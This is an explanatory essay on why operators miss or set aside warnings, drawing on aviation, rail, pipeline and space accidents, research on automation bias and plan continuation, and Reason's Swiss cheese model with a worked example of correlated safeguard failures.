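On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Larnaca, Cyprus, with its cabin pressure control set to manual after a maintenance check. The crew did not notice the setting, and the cabin failed to pressurise properly as the aircraft climbed. At about 12,000 feet a horn sounded. The aircraft used the same horn to warn pilots on the ground that they had not set it up correctly for take-off and to warn them in the air that the cabin air was getting too thin.

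The Greek investigators concluded that the crew of Helios Airways Flight 522 mistook the cabin altitude warning for the take-off warning. The captain radioed the airline about a take-off warning and then a cooling fault while the aircraft kept climbing. Both pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The aircraft flew on under autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board.

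The crew heard the horn and tried to deal with it rather than ignoring it, but they were working on the wrong problem. A history of false alarms does not explain this mistake, and neither does a flood of warnings, since the confusion began with a single sound. The case is less informative about why they never corrected the mistake. Other signs followed, including a light showing that the passengers' oxygen masks had dropped, but by then the lack of oxygen was probably impairing the pilots' thinking.

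The crew of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, received a different kind of confusing signal. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Then the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, and the aircraft's computers rejected the readings the warning depended on, so the warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

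A pilot who tried to infer the warning's meaning from when it sounded could therefore have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the crew never identified the stall, and all 228 people on board died. But this misleading pattern began only after the 54 seconds, so it cannot explain why the crew did not respond earlier. They may not have heard the warning, as in the simulator studies, or they may have doubted it, since their speed readings had just failed and the warning had already sounded briefly a minute or so before. Neither pilot mentioned the warning on the recording, which is consistent with both explanations.

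### Cancelling by reflex

British trains have an Automatic Warning System (AWS) that sounds a bell in the cab when the signal ahead is green and a horn when it is yellow or red. If the driver does not press a button within a few seconds of the horn, the brakes come on. By pressing the button, the driver confirms having noticed the signal and remains responsible for braking.

On 5 October 1999, a train leaving London's Paddington Station passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided with a high-speed train, killing 31 people and injuring more than 400. The driver had cancelled the Automatic Warning System (AWS) horn, which sounded the same for caution signals as for red ones. *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry* (Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, 2021), drawing on earlier analyses, reports that he did so out of habit after passing several caution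 signals in a row.

Every horn correctly warned of a restrictive signal ahead, so this was not a cry-wolf case. Habituation, the weakening of a response to a warning that is repeated without consequence, could still have made the driver less likely to look up and brake hard. Those actions were rarely necessary, because most restrictive signals were yellow. The driver had to press the button every time, however, so pressing it became easier and more automatic with practice. The design let the driver press the button without looking up or braking.

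Habit is unlikely to be the whole explanation at Ladbroke Grove. The driver had finished his training only two weeks earlier, so he had not spent years cancelling horns. Bridges and electrical equipment partly hid the signals, and during training he had never seen the one he passed showing red. Stanton and Walker, whose analysis Ahmadi Rad and colleagues summarise, suggest that he may have thought the horn referred to a speed restriction sign under a bridge. The driver died in the crash, so investigators could not ask him. Pressing the cancel button would look the same on the record whether he acted by reflex, misread the horn or expected the signal to change.

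### Relying on the machine to notice

Operators can also miss a hazard because they expect a machine to warn them and so check too little themselves, which psychologists call automation complacency. Automation bias is a broader habit of relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence. It produces omission errors, where the machine gives no warning and the operator does nothing, and commission errors, where the operator follows bad advice from the machine.

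Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simplified flight simulation that included watching a set of gauges, and some had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. The gauges were always right, and the students knew this. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong instructions even though the gauges contradicted them.

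The figures cover only the events the aid missed, so they do not show that the students would have done better without it overall. An aid that catches nearly every event can reduce the total number missed even if it makes people worse at catching the rest. The commission errors are harder to excuse, because the students had the correct information in front of them.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for people's attention. In an experiment Parasuraman published with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, people often missed the failures of an automated engine-monitoring system when they also had to track a target and manage fuel. They missed very few when watching the engines was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency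 and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They reported that practice did not remove complacency and that instructions did not prevent the bias. They attributed both largely to attention. On their account, an operator may fail to look at the evidence, or may look at it without taking in that it contradicts the machine.

On this view, load explains much of automation bias, though calling operators "complacent" can easily become a way of blaming them. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should call operators complacent only if they check less often than they should, given how reliable the machine is and what else needs watching. By that test, an operator who rarely double-checks a very reliable detector may be dividing their time well, even though they will occasionally miss a hazard.

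Accident reports seldom apply such a test. At Southall in west London in 1997, a high-speed train passed caution signals without slowing and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Its Automatic Warning System (AWS) was not working, and the driver was packing his bag for the end of the journey. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues report complacency as the primary cause. The driver plainly failed to watch the signals, but showing that he did so because he relied on the AWS would require evidence of how he normally drove with and without it.

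### Warnings dismissed with time to spare

Load cannot explain every dismissal, and even a clear effect of load does not show that people failed to notice. An extra task brought back the cry-wolf effect among Manzey and colleagues' students, who could still see their alarms. Extra work can therefore increase deliberate discounting as well as inattentional deafness, and counting unanswered alarms will not distinguish the two. Researchers need to find out whether the person noticed, either by asking soon afterwards or by examining what the person did next, which is why the Helios captain's radio calls are useful evidence.

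Some operators have dismissed warnings when they had little else to do. The Therac-25 operator in Hamilton who kept resuming treatment had one patient and one message to deal with. The "no dose" display was misleading, so misreading explains part of what happened, but the operator was not facing many alarms at once or a competing emergency.

Even at Three Mile Island, the operators noticed the sign that mattered and had time to think about it, and they explained it away. During the first hours they checked the temperature in the pipe beyond the stuck relief valve. It was well above the level at which, under their written procedure, they should have suspected an open valve. But they knew the valve had been leaking for weeks and had opened briefly at the start of the accident, so a high reading did not surprise them.

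## The view that plans, rank and pressure lead people to set warnings aside

The operators at Three Mile Island had an innocent explanation for the hot pipe, which let them carry on with what they were doing. Some researchers think many dismissed warnings follow this pattern. Someone notices the warning and understands that it could mean danger, but explains it away because the group is committed to a plan, a senior person has already decided, or stopping would be costly. The explanation is usually sincere, so the people involved may not feel they are taking a risk.

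### Pressing on with a plan

Judith Orasanu, a psychologist at NASA, studied airline accidents in the 1990s and found that crews often kept to their original plan after signs that they should change it, a pattern researchers call plan continuation. Her NASA colleague Key Dismukes, with Benjamin Berman and Loukia Loukopoulos, described the same pattern in *The Limits of Expertise* (2007), a study of 19 US airline accidents. Dismukes and Berman thought it was largely unconscious and grew stronger as a task neared completion. Continuing the approach is the default for a crew about to land, and conditions often worsen so gradually that no single moment seems like the time to stop.

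In the plan-continuation explanation, commitment to a plan makes the hazard seem less likely. A newcomer with no stake in the plan should therefore see more danger in the same readings, even if they are just as busy and have heard as many false alarms. The drawbacks of stopping do not by themselves distinguish this explanation from the cry-wolf effect, because an operator who weighs them calmly will also answer fewer warnings as they increase.

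### When exceptions become normal

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket joint, and hot gas escaped past them. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, judged the damage acceptable and then used that judgement as the baseline for the next flight. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

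The damaged seals were a genuine warning that the joints were not working as designed. Engineers had learned that a shuttle could survive the damage, and regulators similarly tolerated reports of close calls around Washington before the midair collision of January 2025. If a group has come to treat a hazard as normal, its limit for stopping is likely to loosen over time, and newcomers are likely to learn the looser limit from their colleagues. A more accurate warning would do little to change this, since nobody doubts the warning.

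### Rank in the cockpit

An authority gradient is a difference in status that makes it hard for a junior person to challenge a senior one. A junior person who notices a danger may then be unable to get the person in charge to act. If authority gradients affect how people respond to warnings, the response should depend on who is in charge, which explanations based on past false alarms or heavy workload would not predict.

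In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents involving crew errors. The captain was flying in more than 80% of them, although captains and first officers usually take turns. One possible reason is that first officers are slower to correct captains than captains are to correct first officers. But captains also tend to take the controls in difficult conditions, which would raise the figure even if rank had no effect on who spoke up.

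Speaking up does not always work either. In September 2025 a regional jet ran off a wet runway at Roanoke, Virginia, and a bed of crushable material stopped it without injuring anyone. Muntean's *First officer twice tried to stop botched landing* reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that the first officer had tried twice to get the captain to abort the landing.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

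The rupture of an oil pipeline at Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010 is better evidence than most accidents because transcripts record what some of the staff said before they knew the outcome. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes the decisions made across three shifts.

The Canadian company Enbridge ran the pipeline, Line 6B, from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July, during a planned shutdown, a corroded section split open just beyond the Marshall pumping station. Three alarms appeared almost at once, and several more followed within five minutes, including the leak-detection software's most serious alarm, for the largest leaks.

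A shift lead referred that alarm to the analyst responsible for the software, who attributed it to column separation, a vapour-filled gap in the oil that forms where the pressure in a pipe falls too low. The alarm cleared within minutes, which seemed to confirm this explanation, but these alarms clear after any shutdown because the oil stops flowing. Under Enbridge's procedures, the combination of signs on the screen called for an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff. The line was already shutting down, but nobody made the calls.

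The shift changed at about 8 p.m., and Enbridge required no written record of the handover. The incoming operator later said nobody had told him about the alarms. He knew a pumping station upstream was out of use for an inspection, so he expected a difficult start and did not question the low pressure at Marshall.

He started the line at 4:04 a.m., and a leak alarm appeared eight minutes later. A second analyst also blamed column separation. Enbridge's rule was to shut down if staff could not restore the column of oil within 10 minutes, but a shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping. Another operator pointed out a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill a line, and the second shift lead estimated that refilling would take about 20 minutes. The operator running the line told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal, at the far end, that either the pipe had drained "or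 else I'm leaking. One of the two." By about 5 a.m. the operator was pumping in oil at 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. He shut the line down at 5:03.

At 6:35 a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor, who thought they could either treat the alarms as a leak or treat them as column separation and try again. The analyst called the alarm "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation, and the supervisor favoured trying again. The Sarnia operator later told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst, and that the analyst had dismissed it. The second start, at 7:20, lasted about half an hour, set off more alarms and produced almost no pressure beyond Marshall. The Line 6B operator told Sarnia, "Something about this feels wrong," just before his shift ended.

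The next operator looked back through the records, found the sudden pressure drop at Marshall and told his shift lead. At 10:16 a.m. the other shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think so, partly because nobody had phoned to report oil, and he was happy for the control room to start the line a third time. People near Marshall had been calling 911 about the smell since the previous evening, but firefighters had looked for a gas leak and found none. At 11:17 a gas company worker called Enbridge to report oil in a creek. The control room closed the valves on either side of the rupture a minute later.

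The pipe had released about 843,000 gallons, and the two restarts accounted for 81% of this. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time the NTSB published its findings.

### An explanation that was partly true

Column separation was probably present, which made it hard to rule out from the control room. Oil pouring out of a rupture also leaves a gap in the pipe, so the software would show column separation whether or not the pipe had ruptured. The second analyst treated the column separation as a reason to distrust the leak alarm. By that reasoning, if a leak was large enough to cause column separation, staff could dismiss the alarm because of it.

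Other evidence could have helped the operators question the analysts' explanation of column separation. The land around Marshall is fairly flat, and column separation usually occurs where a pipe changes height. Pumping should also have closed a vapour gap and raised the pressure. The NTSB found that operators accepted the explanation without first checking the height of the line or its past pressures and alarms.

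Experience with false alarms explains part of this. Many staff had seen column separation set off leak alarms, but few had seen a rupture. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* quotes pipeline safety expert Richard Kuprewicz as saying that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. On Line 6B, however, the control room had attributed only three such alarms to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. False alarms do not explain why staff tried a second start after the flow figures had shown that most of the oil was missing. Overload is also a poor explanation, since staff had more than two hours to think between the starts.

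The shift changes are a rough test of plan continuation, which predicts that newcomers should see more danger. The first change does not count because the new operator did not receive the evidence. After the second, a new operator quickly found the pressure drop and a new shift lead wanted to send someone to look, as the theory predicts. But the regional manager, who was also new to the problem, was ready to allow a third start. The newcomers had received the readings along with the outgoing staff's explanation that the trouble was column separation.

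Staff deferred to expertise more than to rank. Operators had the authority to stop the line, and the on-call supervisor outranked everyone else in the discussion of the second start. Yet they deferred to an analyst who was outside the chain of command. He had spent 20 years as an operator, while the man at the controls had 3.5 years' experience. Under their flowchart, analysts were supposed to report that the software was unreliable and leave the decision to the operator, but control room staff expected them to say whether an alarm was "valid" or "false". The analyst could therefore assume that the operator would still check for a leak, when the operator thought the analyst had just ruled one out.

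The case for normalisation is stronger. Enbridge had adopted the 10-minute limit after a rupture in 1991, when operators in the same control room blamed column separation and faulty instruments and pumped oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. The NTSB cited Vaughan and described a "culture of deviance", but her account of Challenger was more about standards shifting until people believed they were complying than about people knowingly breaking rules. The draft procedure fits her account well, because it gave the shift lead a calculation that made pumping for more than 10 minutes seem legitimate, even though he knew it was only a draft.

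There is less evidence of pressure to keep to a schedule. Enbridge had deliveries planned for that morning, but the NTSB attributed the restarts to poor training, teamwork and procedures, and did not suggest that anyone kept pumping for fear of a delay.

### Warnings on the approach

On 22 May 2020 Pakistan International Airlines Flight 8303, an Airbus A320, approached Karachi too high and too fast. This account comes from a summary by the trade news site FlightGlobal of the final report, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Board of Pakistan's *Accident of Pakistan International Airlines Flight PIA 8303* (2023). Investigators believed that the first officer raised the landing gear during the approach without saying so, but gave no reason for it. Overspeed warnings kept sounding because the crew had extended the flaps before slowing down enough. The first officer asked whether to fly an orbit,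 a full circle that would have given them time to lose height, but the captain rejected the idea and took the controls.

At 500 feet the aircraft was flying at 220 knots, nearly 100 knots faster than usual. AIN's *AAIB Releases Preliminary Report on PK8303 A320 Crash* (2020) lists warnings about overspeed, the landing gear and proximity to the ground. The aircraft landed on its engines, scraped along the runway and took off again. Both damaged engines then failed, and the aircraft crashed into houses, killing 97 of the 99 people on board and one person on the ground.

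The captain's refusal to fly an orbit fits both plan continuation and an authority gradient. The response to the landing gear warning is harder to interpret. Investigators wrote in their preliminary report that the crew "disregarded" it, according to an earlier FlightGlobal article. But if the first officer never mentioned raising the gear, the captain may have thought it was still down. He could then have missed the new warning among others he already had an explanation for.

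A more recent accident is still under investigation. On 6 September 2026, a Boeing 767 carrying cargo for Amazon ran off the end of a runway in Miami and hit two vehicles, killing five people. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun of 21 Air Flight 7598* (2026) gives a preliminary timeline from the flight recorders. More than a minute before touchdown, one pilot cautioned that they were too fast and kept commenting on the speed. Automated voices warned about the rate of descent and that the plane was too low. The call for a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away, did not come until about 16 seconds after touchdown.

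CBS News' *NTSB report*, an account of the fuller preliminary report of 1 October, reports that the first officer warned the captain, who was flying. It was their first day flying together. *Pilots of crashed Amazon cargo plane were unaware of wind conditions* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the captain did not acknowledge all of the comments aloud. The controller had also failed to give the crew the required wind information. The NTSB has not stated a cause. The captain may have disagreed, been too busy to reply or not heard, so the timeline alone cannot show whether rank played any part.

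### The problem of hindsight

Critics object that investigators infer these motives by working backwards from the outcome. Someone who knows that the pipe had burst will tend to see every innocent explanation as an excuse. If column separation had been the only problem at Marshall, much of the same discussion would look like competent troubleshooting. The critics' concern is that "plan continuation" may describe little more than people continuing with a plan that had a bad outcome.

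Flight data partly answer this objection, because recorders cover ordinary flights as well as crashes. Airlines set limits on speed, descent rate and other settings that an aircraft must meet by a certain height. An approach outside those limits is called unstable, and airlines generally require crews to abandon it. In a 2017 study for the Flight Safety Foundation, Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis put unstable approaches at around 3% to 4% of the total and reported that crews abandoned only about 3% of those. At a rate of 3.5%, 100,000 approaches would include 3,500 unstable ones, and crews would continue about 3,400 of them, almost always landing safely. The habit of carrying on that investigators find in accidents therefore also exists on flights that land safely.

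But critics can also argue from the same figures that if continuing is nearly always harmless, an unstable approach is a warning with very low predictive value, which crews may discount much as they would a false alarm. Going around also has its own risks. The data show how often crews continue but don't explain why they do.

In 1999 Rhoda and Pawlak, two researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, compared flight tracks with weather radar around Dallas–Fort Worth airport. They found that pilots were more likely to fly into thunderstorms when they were close to the airport, following another aircraft or more than 15 minutes late. Following another aircraft may be sensible, since its safe passage is some evidence about the storm. Being late does not make a storm safer, but it gives the pilot more reason to avoid a detour, so a pilot who judged the danger correctly might still fly into it. To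 distinguish this from plan continuation, researchers would need to know how dangerous the late pilots thought the storm was.

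## The view that accidents happen when several safeguards fail together

Most unstable approaches end in safe landings, so a disregarded warning rarely causes an accident on its own. At Marshall, the pipe had also corroded and firefighters had searched for the wrong kind of leak. In James Reason's layered-defence model, accidents result from combinations of failures like these.

### How Reason built the model

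Reason studied everyday slips before he studied accidents. In the early 1970s he was making tea when his cat began howling for food, and he put a spoonful of cat food in the teapot. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history and defence of the model, describes how he then started recording his own and other people's slips. After Chernobyl, Challenger and other disasters of the 1980s, he became more interested in the organisations in which people made their mistakes. In 1988 he compared latent weaknesses to "resident pathogens", which a body can carry for years without falling ill. He predicted that systems with more of these weaknesses would have more accidents, and argued that managers could find and remove them in advance, whereas active failures are hard to foresee.

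The layers came from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. Nuclear plants rely on "defence in depth", meaning several barriers in succession, so that no single failure releases radiation. In 1987 Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. The version in Reason's book *Human Error* (1990) had five planes: senior decision-makers, line managers, preconditions such as training and equipment, the work itself, and defences, which were the only barriers in the ordinary sense.

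Reason changed the drawing several times. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he kept only the defences between a hazard and a loss, and showed the causes of the holes separately. In his 2000 article in the *British Medical Journal*, he left out those causes and drew the defences as slices of Swiss cheese, an image that the Australian air safety investigator Rob Lee had suggested. He wrote in the article that the holes in real safeguards keep opening, shutting and moving. A cross-check that works on one flight may fail on the next because somebody interrupts it. Harm normally requires holes in many layers to line up at once.

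Two of the changes affect what investigators look for. On Wreathall's advice, Reason replaced "latent error" with "latent condition", because a manager can make a reasonable decision that still leaves a weakness. By 1993 he had also drawn a direct path from management decisions to weakened defences. He had read reports on accidents such as Challenger and concluded that a disaster could happen without any unsafe act by the people at the controls.

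### Four levels and 19 categories

The cheese diagram does not define what counts as a slice or a hole. In 2000, Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who had been studying accidents in US naval aviation, tried to fill this gap with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Its later and better-known version has 19 categories at four levels.

| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Decision errors; skill-based errors; perceptual errors; routine violations; exceptional violations |
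| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment; technological environment; adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; crew resource management; personal readiness |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations |
| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; organisational process |

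An investigator starts with the unsafe act and works down the table, asking at each level what made the failure above it more likely. Routine violations are habitual rule breaches that supervisors tolerate, while exceptional violations are isolated breaches that management would not condone. "Crew resource management" covers how well the crew communicated and shared the work.

The shared list lets analysts count causes across hundreds of accidents, which they cannot do with free-form reports. But it also changes the meaning of a slice from a safeguard, as in Reason's 2000 article, to a level of the organisation. One of the HFACS levels, unsafe acts, is not a defence. Later writing has mixed the two versions. For example, Manno's *Safety* (2014), an article from a US Air Force safety office, credits Reason with the four levels and describes each slice as an opportunity to stop an error.

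HFACS also covers only human and organisational failings. An investigator who wants to know which barriers stood between a mistake and its consequences has to list them separately, as Australian investigators did after a flight from Sydney in 2015.

### The missing zero

On 10 March 2015, AirAsia X Flight 223, an Airbus A330 with 222 people on board, took off from Sydney for Kuala Lumpur. It turned left instead of right, crossing the departure path of a parallel runway. No one was injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Data entry and navigational issues involving Airbus A330-343X 9M-XXM* (2016), examines each check that could have caught the original mistake.

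The A330 has three inertial units, which work out the aircraft's position by sensing every movement from a known starting point, so an error in the starting point makes the later positions wrong too. The first officer would normally have done most of the cockpit preparation while the captain inspected the outside of the aircraft. That day they swapped because the captain's hearing protection was not available. The captain copied the gate's coordinates from a sign outside the window. The longitude was 15109.8, meaning 151 degrees and 9.8 minutes east, but he left out the zero. The system read the remaining digits as 15 degrees and 19.8 minutes east, which placed the aircraft's starting point near Cape Town, about 11,000 kilometres away.

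The mistake also affected the heading displays. The difference between magnetic and true north depends on location, and the aircraft's computers applied the correction for South Africa. The displayed headings were therefore about 38 degrees too high, showing 193 on a runway pointing to 155 degrees. The departure route required a right turn towards about 170 degrees, but turning from a displayed heading of 193 to 170 meant turning left.

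The table lists the safeguards that might have prevented or caught the error before take-off. The ATSB did not sort the weaknesses into active and latent, so the last column is this report's own classification, based on Reason's definitions.

| Safeguard | What it should have caught | Why it did not | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended way of entering the position | Large typing errors | Airbus advised using keys that adjust the airport's stored coordinates in small steps, but the captain typed all 16 characters | Active |
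| Automatic comparison with GPS | An entered position that GPS contradicts | The aircraft lacked a software update available since 2013 | Latent |
| "Realign" message | A starting position far from the aircraft's last one | It probably appeared, but it looked like a routine prompt that the captain thought could appear twice | Both |
| First officer's check of the entries | The wrong longitude | He did not notice it, and he rarely found errors in this check | Active |
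| Comparison of headings with the standby compass | The 38-degree error | The pilots had the wrong display modes selected and said only "check" instead of reading out each heading; the compass was small and out of the way | Both |
| Comparison of the inertial units with the flight computer | Positions more than 5 nautical miles apart | All three units had the same wrong starting point | Latent |
| Look at the map display | An aircraft symbol with no airport around it | The pilots probably omitted the check or used a setting that hid the error | Active |
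| Fault chimes and messages | The failure of GPS integrity checks | The pilots heard chimes but did not recall any message, so they continued | Unclear |
| Automatic position update at take-off | A position that does not match the runway | The error was too large for the system to correct in time | Latent |

The "realign" message was an inconsistency warning, but it is hard to say that the captain dismissed it. Every flight began with a prompt to align the units, and the "realign" message had a similar colour and appeared close to where that prompt had been. The captain wrongly believed that some of the airline's A330s needed the same command twice. He could not remember whether he had given it twice that day. If he did, he confirmed the mistake that the warning was meant to catch. His response seems closer to the Helios crew's misreading of their warning horn than to a pilot discounting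 a warning he distrusts.

Part of the message's detection logic uses the latitude that the inertial units estimate from the Earth's rotation. This could not have caught the error, because Cape Town and Sydney are at almost the same latitude. Only the comparison with the aircraft's last recorded position could have revealed it.

The pilots took two other checks as evidence that the system was ready, but neither could have caught this error, so neither counts as a failed safeguard against it. The pilots compared the distance and fuel in the computer with the paper flight plan, and the figures matched because both came from the planned route. They also saw a message that GPS was working with high accuracy, but the system had probably not yet compared GPS with the entered position. When it did, it used the wrong position to check the satellites and rejected the correct GPS signal.

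The crew also did not pursue some small signs that something was wrong. The first officer saw something flash on the captain's display, too briefly to read, and did not mention it because no fault message accompanied it. During the line-up or take-off roll he switched his map through every available range, and the ATSB thinks he may have been trying to make sense of an odd picture. His silence about the flash would probably fall under crew resource management in HFACS.

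### After take-off

As the aircraft left the ground, an automatic voice warned of terrain ahead. The warning was false because the system compared known terrain with the aircraft's calculated position, which was wrong. The captain could see that the way was clear and told the first officer to disregard the warning. On the evidence this was the right decision, since the escape manoeuvre would have meant a sudden steep climb in busy airspace. But the ATSB concluded that the alert had probably distracted both pilots from the left turn. A safeguard against one hazard thus made another harder to notice. Models that depict safeguards as a row of passive slices do not show this effect.

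Air traffic controllers saw the turn on radar, questioned the crew and held another aircraft on the parallel runway. They then asked for the standby compass reading and used it to guide the crew clear of other traffic.

The pilots' attempt to repair the system made things worse. The aircraft's electronic monitoring system, which normally displays a fault and the steps to take, displayed no guidance. This was a latent condition, since the designers had not provided for the situation and training had not covered it. The captain told the first officer to "reset the nav". The first officer had recently practised for frozen airspeed probes, the fault that began the Air France 447 accident, and suspected something similar. He proposed switching the units off and on again, and the captain said "yes".

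Airline pilots confirm with each other before moving critical switches. The first officer was waiting with his hand near the switches when a radio call interrupted the pilots. After the call he turned off two of the three units without clear confirmation, which was an active failure. The autopilot disconnected and the captain lost most of his flight display. The crew could now land only by sight, and cloud over Sydney had ruled that out, so controllers guided the aircraft to Melbourne, where it landed nearly two hours after take-off. Creedy (2016), in *AirAsia X under Aussie safety scrutiny*, reports that Australia's aviation regulator then increased its inspections of the airline's aircraft.

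### Why counting safeguards can mislead

Nine safeguards sound like a lot of protection. If three safeguards each fail 1 time in 10, and their failures are independent, all three fail together

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 1 time in 1,000. By the same reasoning, nine would fail together once in a billion times. Yet Airbus had received 13 reports of similar incidents since January 2010, or about two a year, from aircraft without the software update.

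The multiplication works only if one failure does not make another more likely. Suppose that some shared condition, such as haste, defeats two of the three safeguards in 5% of cases. In those cases only the remaining safeguard is left, and it fails 1 time in 10. In the other 95%, all three work or fail independently as before. The chance that all three fail is now

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00595,

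or about 6 in 1,000. The shared condition is absent 19 times out of 20 and still makes the accident six times as likely.

The increase is partly due to the two affected safeguards failing more often overall, in 14.5% of cases instead of 10%. But most of the increase would remain even if each safeguard's overall failure rate stayed at 10%. All three would then fail together in about 5.3 of every 1,000 cases. An auditor who tested the safeguards separately would find the expected 10% failure rate for each, multiply the three rates, and underestimate the risk by a factor of about five.

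The shared condition also affects the value of adding another safeguard. A fourth safeguard that is independent of the others and fails 1 time in 10 reduces the figure from 6 in 1,000 to 0.6 in 1,000. If the shared condition defeats the new safeguard too, the figure falls only to 5.1 in 1,000. Improving one of the two affected safeguards, so that it fails on its own 1 time in 100, has the same small effect. Removing the shared condition would be much better.

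*Swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives a hospital example. A hurried technician hangs an X-ray film backwards, and a hurried surgeon fails to notice. Two people are supposed to check the film, but the same time pressure makes both more likely to miss an error. AHRQ thinks that safeguards in health care fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent, and blames conditions such as badly designed work schedules.

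On Flight 223, the wrong longitude was the shared cause of several failures. It put the same error into all three inertial units and the main heading displays, made the take-off update fail, and led the aircraft to reject GPS. Comparing the three units protects well against one of them breaking down, but it could not reveal a mistake that the captain had entered into all three. Routine probably weakened the human checks in a similar way. Both pilots were doing things they did before every flight, and neither had much reason to expect an error.

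The 1-in-10 failure rate may also be too low for a human check. The ATSB cites a 2004 study by Thomas, Petrilli and Dawson in which crews detected fewer than half of their own errors. If one of the three safeguards fails half the time and the other two fail 1 time in 10, all three fail together 5 times in 1,000, even when they are independent. Two alarms on one console, for example, are not independent if the operator has learned from one of them to discount both.

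The controllers had radar and a view of the other traffic, neither of which depended on what the captain had typed. That independence probably mattered more than the number of earlier checks. In 2007, a controller also noticed a similar error on an Airbus A320 that had left Sydney. Maintenance staff had introduced the error, and the crew had missed it in several checks.

### When investigators look too hard

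Once investigators expect latent conditions, they will usually find some. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, complained that the search for them had become dogmatic. Their main example was the Qantas Boeing 747 that ran off a wet runway in Bangkok in 1999. The captain ordered a go-around just before touchdown, then about four seconds later silently pulled the thrust levers back, although the first officer was flying. Using Reason's model, the ATSB identified deficiencies in the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues thought these were minor compared with the captain's reversal, and that the investigators should have concentrated on explaining it.

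They were right that the reversal needed more explanation. Their argument that if the act was irrational then "none of the latent failures are relevant" is less convincing. People sometimes do inexplicable things, and other safeguards exist partly for that reason. Better preparation for a waterlogged runway might have helped the crew stop the aircraft even after a bad decision to land. One of the paper's authors, John Faulkner, had also been Qantas's manager of flight safety, which is a reason for caution about a judgement that plays down the airline's part.

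Their broader objection, a version of the hindsight problem, is harder to answer. Every organisation has latent conditions, and they also existed on all the days when nothing happened. Young and colleagues report that Reason himself raised this at two conferences in 2003, saying that remote factors have little causal specificity, that many systems share them, and that their presence does not distinguish an accident from normal operation. He had already suggested in 1997 that the focus might have shifted too far towards causes distant from the event.

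The missing software update on Flight 223 shows that some latent conditions can explain an event much more specifically than others. By 2016 about 46% of the 515 affected aircraft had the update, so roughly 280 were flying without it, yet Airbus heard of only about two incidents a year. The missing update is a poor predictor of trouble on any particular flight, but its causal role is very specific, because with the update the aircraft would have taken its position from GPS or rejected the captain's entry. A finding of "poor safety culture" would also be a poor predictor, since it would apply to many airlines, and nobody could say exactly what it had changed that morning.

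The ATSB could not determine why the aircraft did not have the update. Airbus had recommended it, but it was not mandatory, and an airline might have skipped it because of cost, oversight or a reasonable view that the risk was small. HFACS has a category for each of these reasons, but choosing one would be guesswork. The safety measures that the ATSB lists for AirAsia X are mostly training and advice to pilots, so an aircraft without the update would still depend on somebody noticing a wrong digit.

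Young and colleagues wanted to keep the model. They thought it worked especially well for railways, where poor maintenance of track or signals had caused several fatal crashes that the drivers could not have prevented. They wanted investigators to treat it as a theory that fits some accidents better than others, and to accept that sometimes "people really do just slip up".

### Whether anything could refute it

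In 2006 Reason, Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès reviewed the model for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. They conceded that it is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods" (quoted in Larouzee and Le Coze), meaning that no experiment could disprove it. Reason replied that he had never intended it to be a scientific model on that level.

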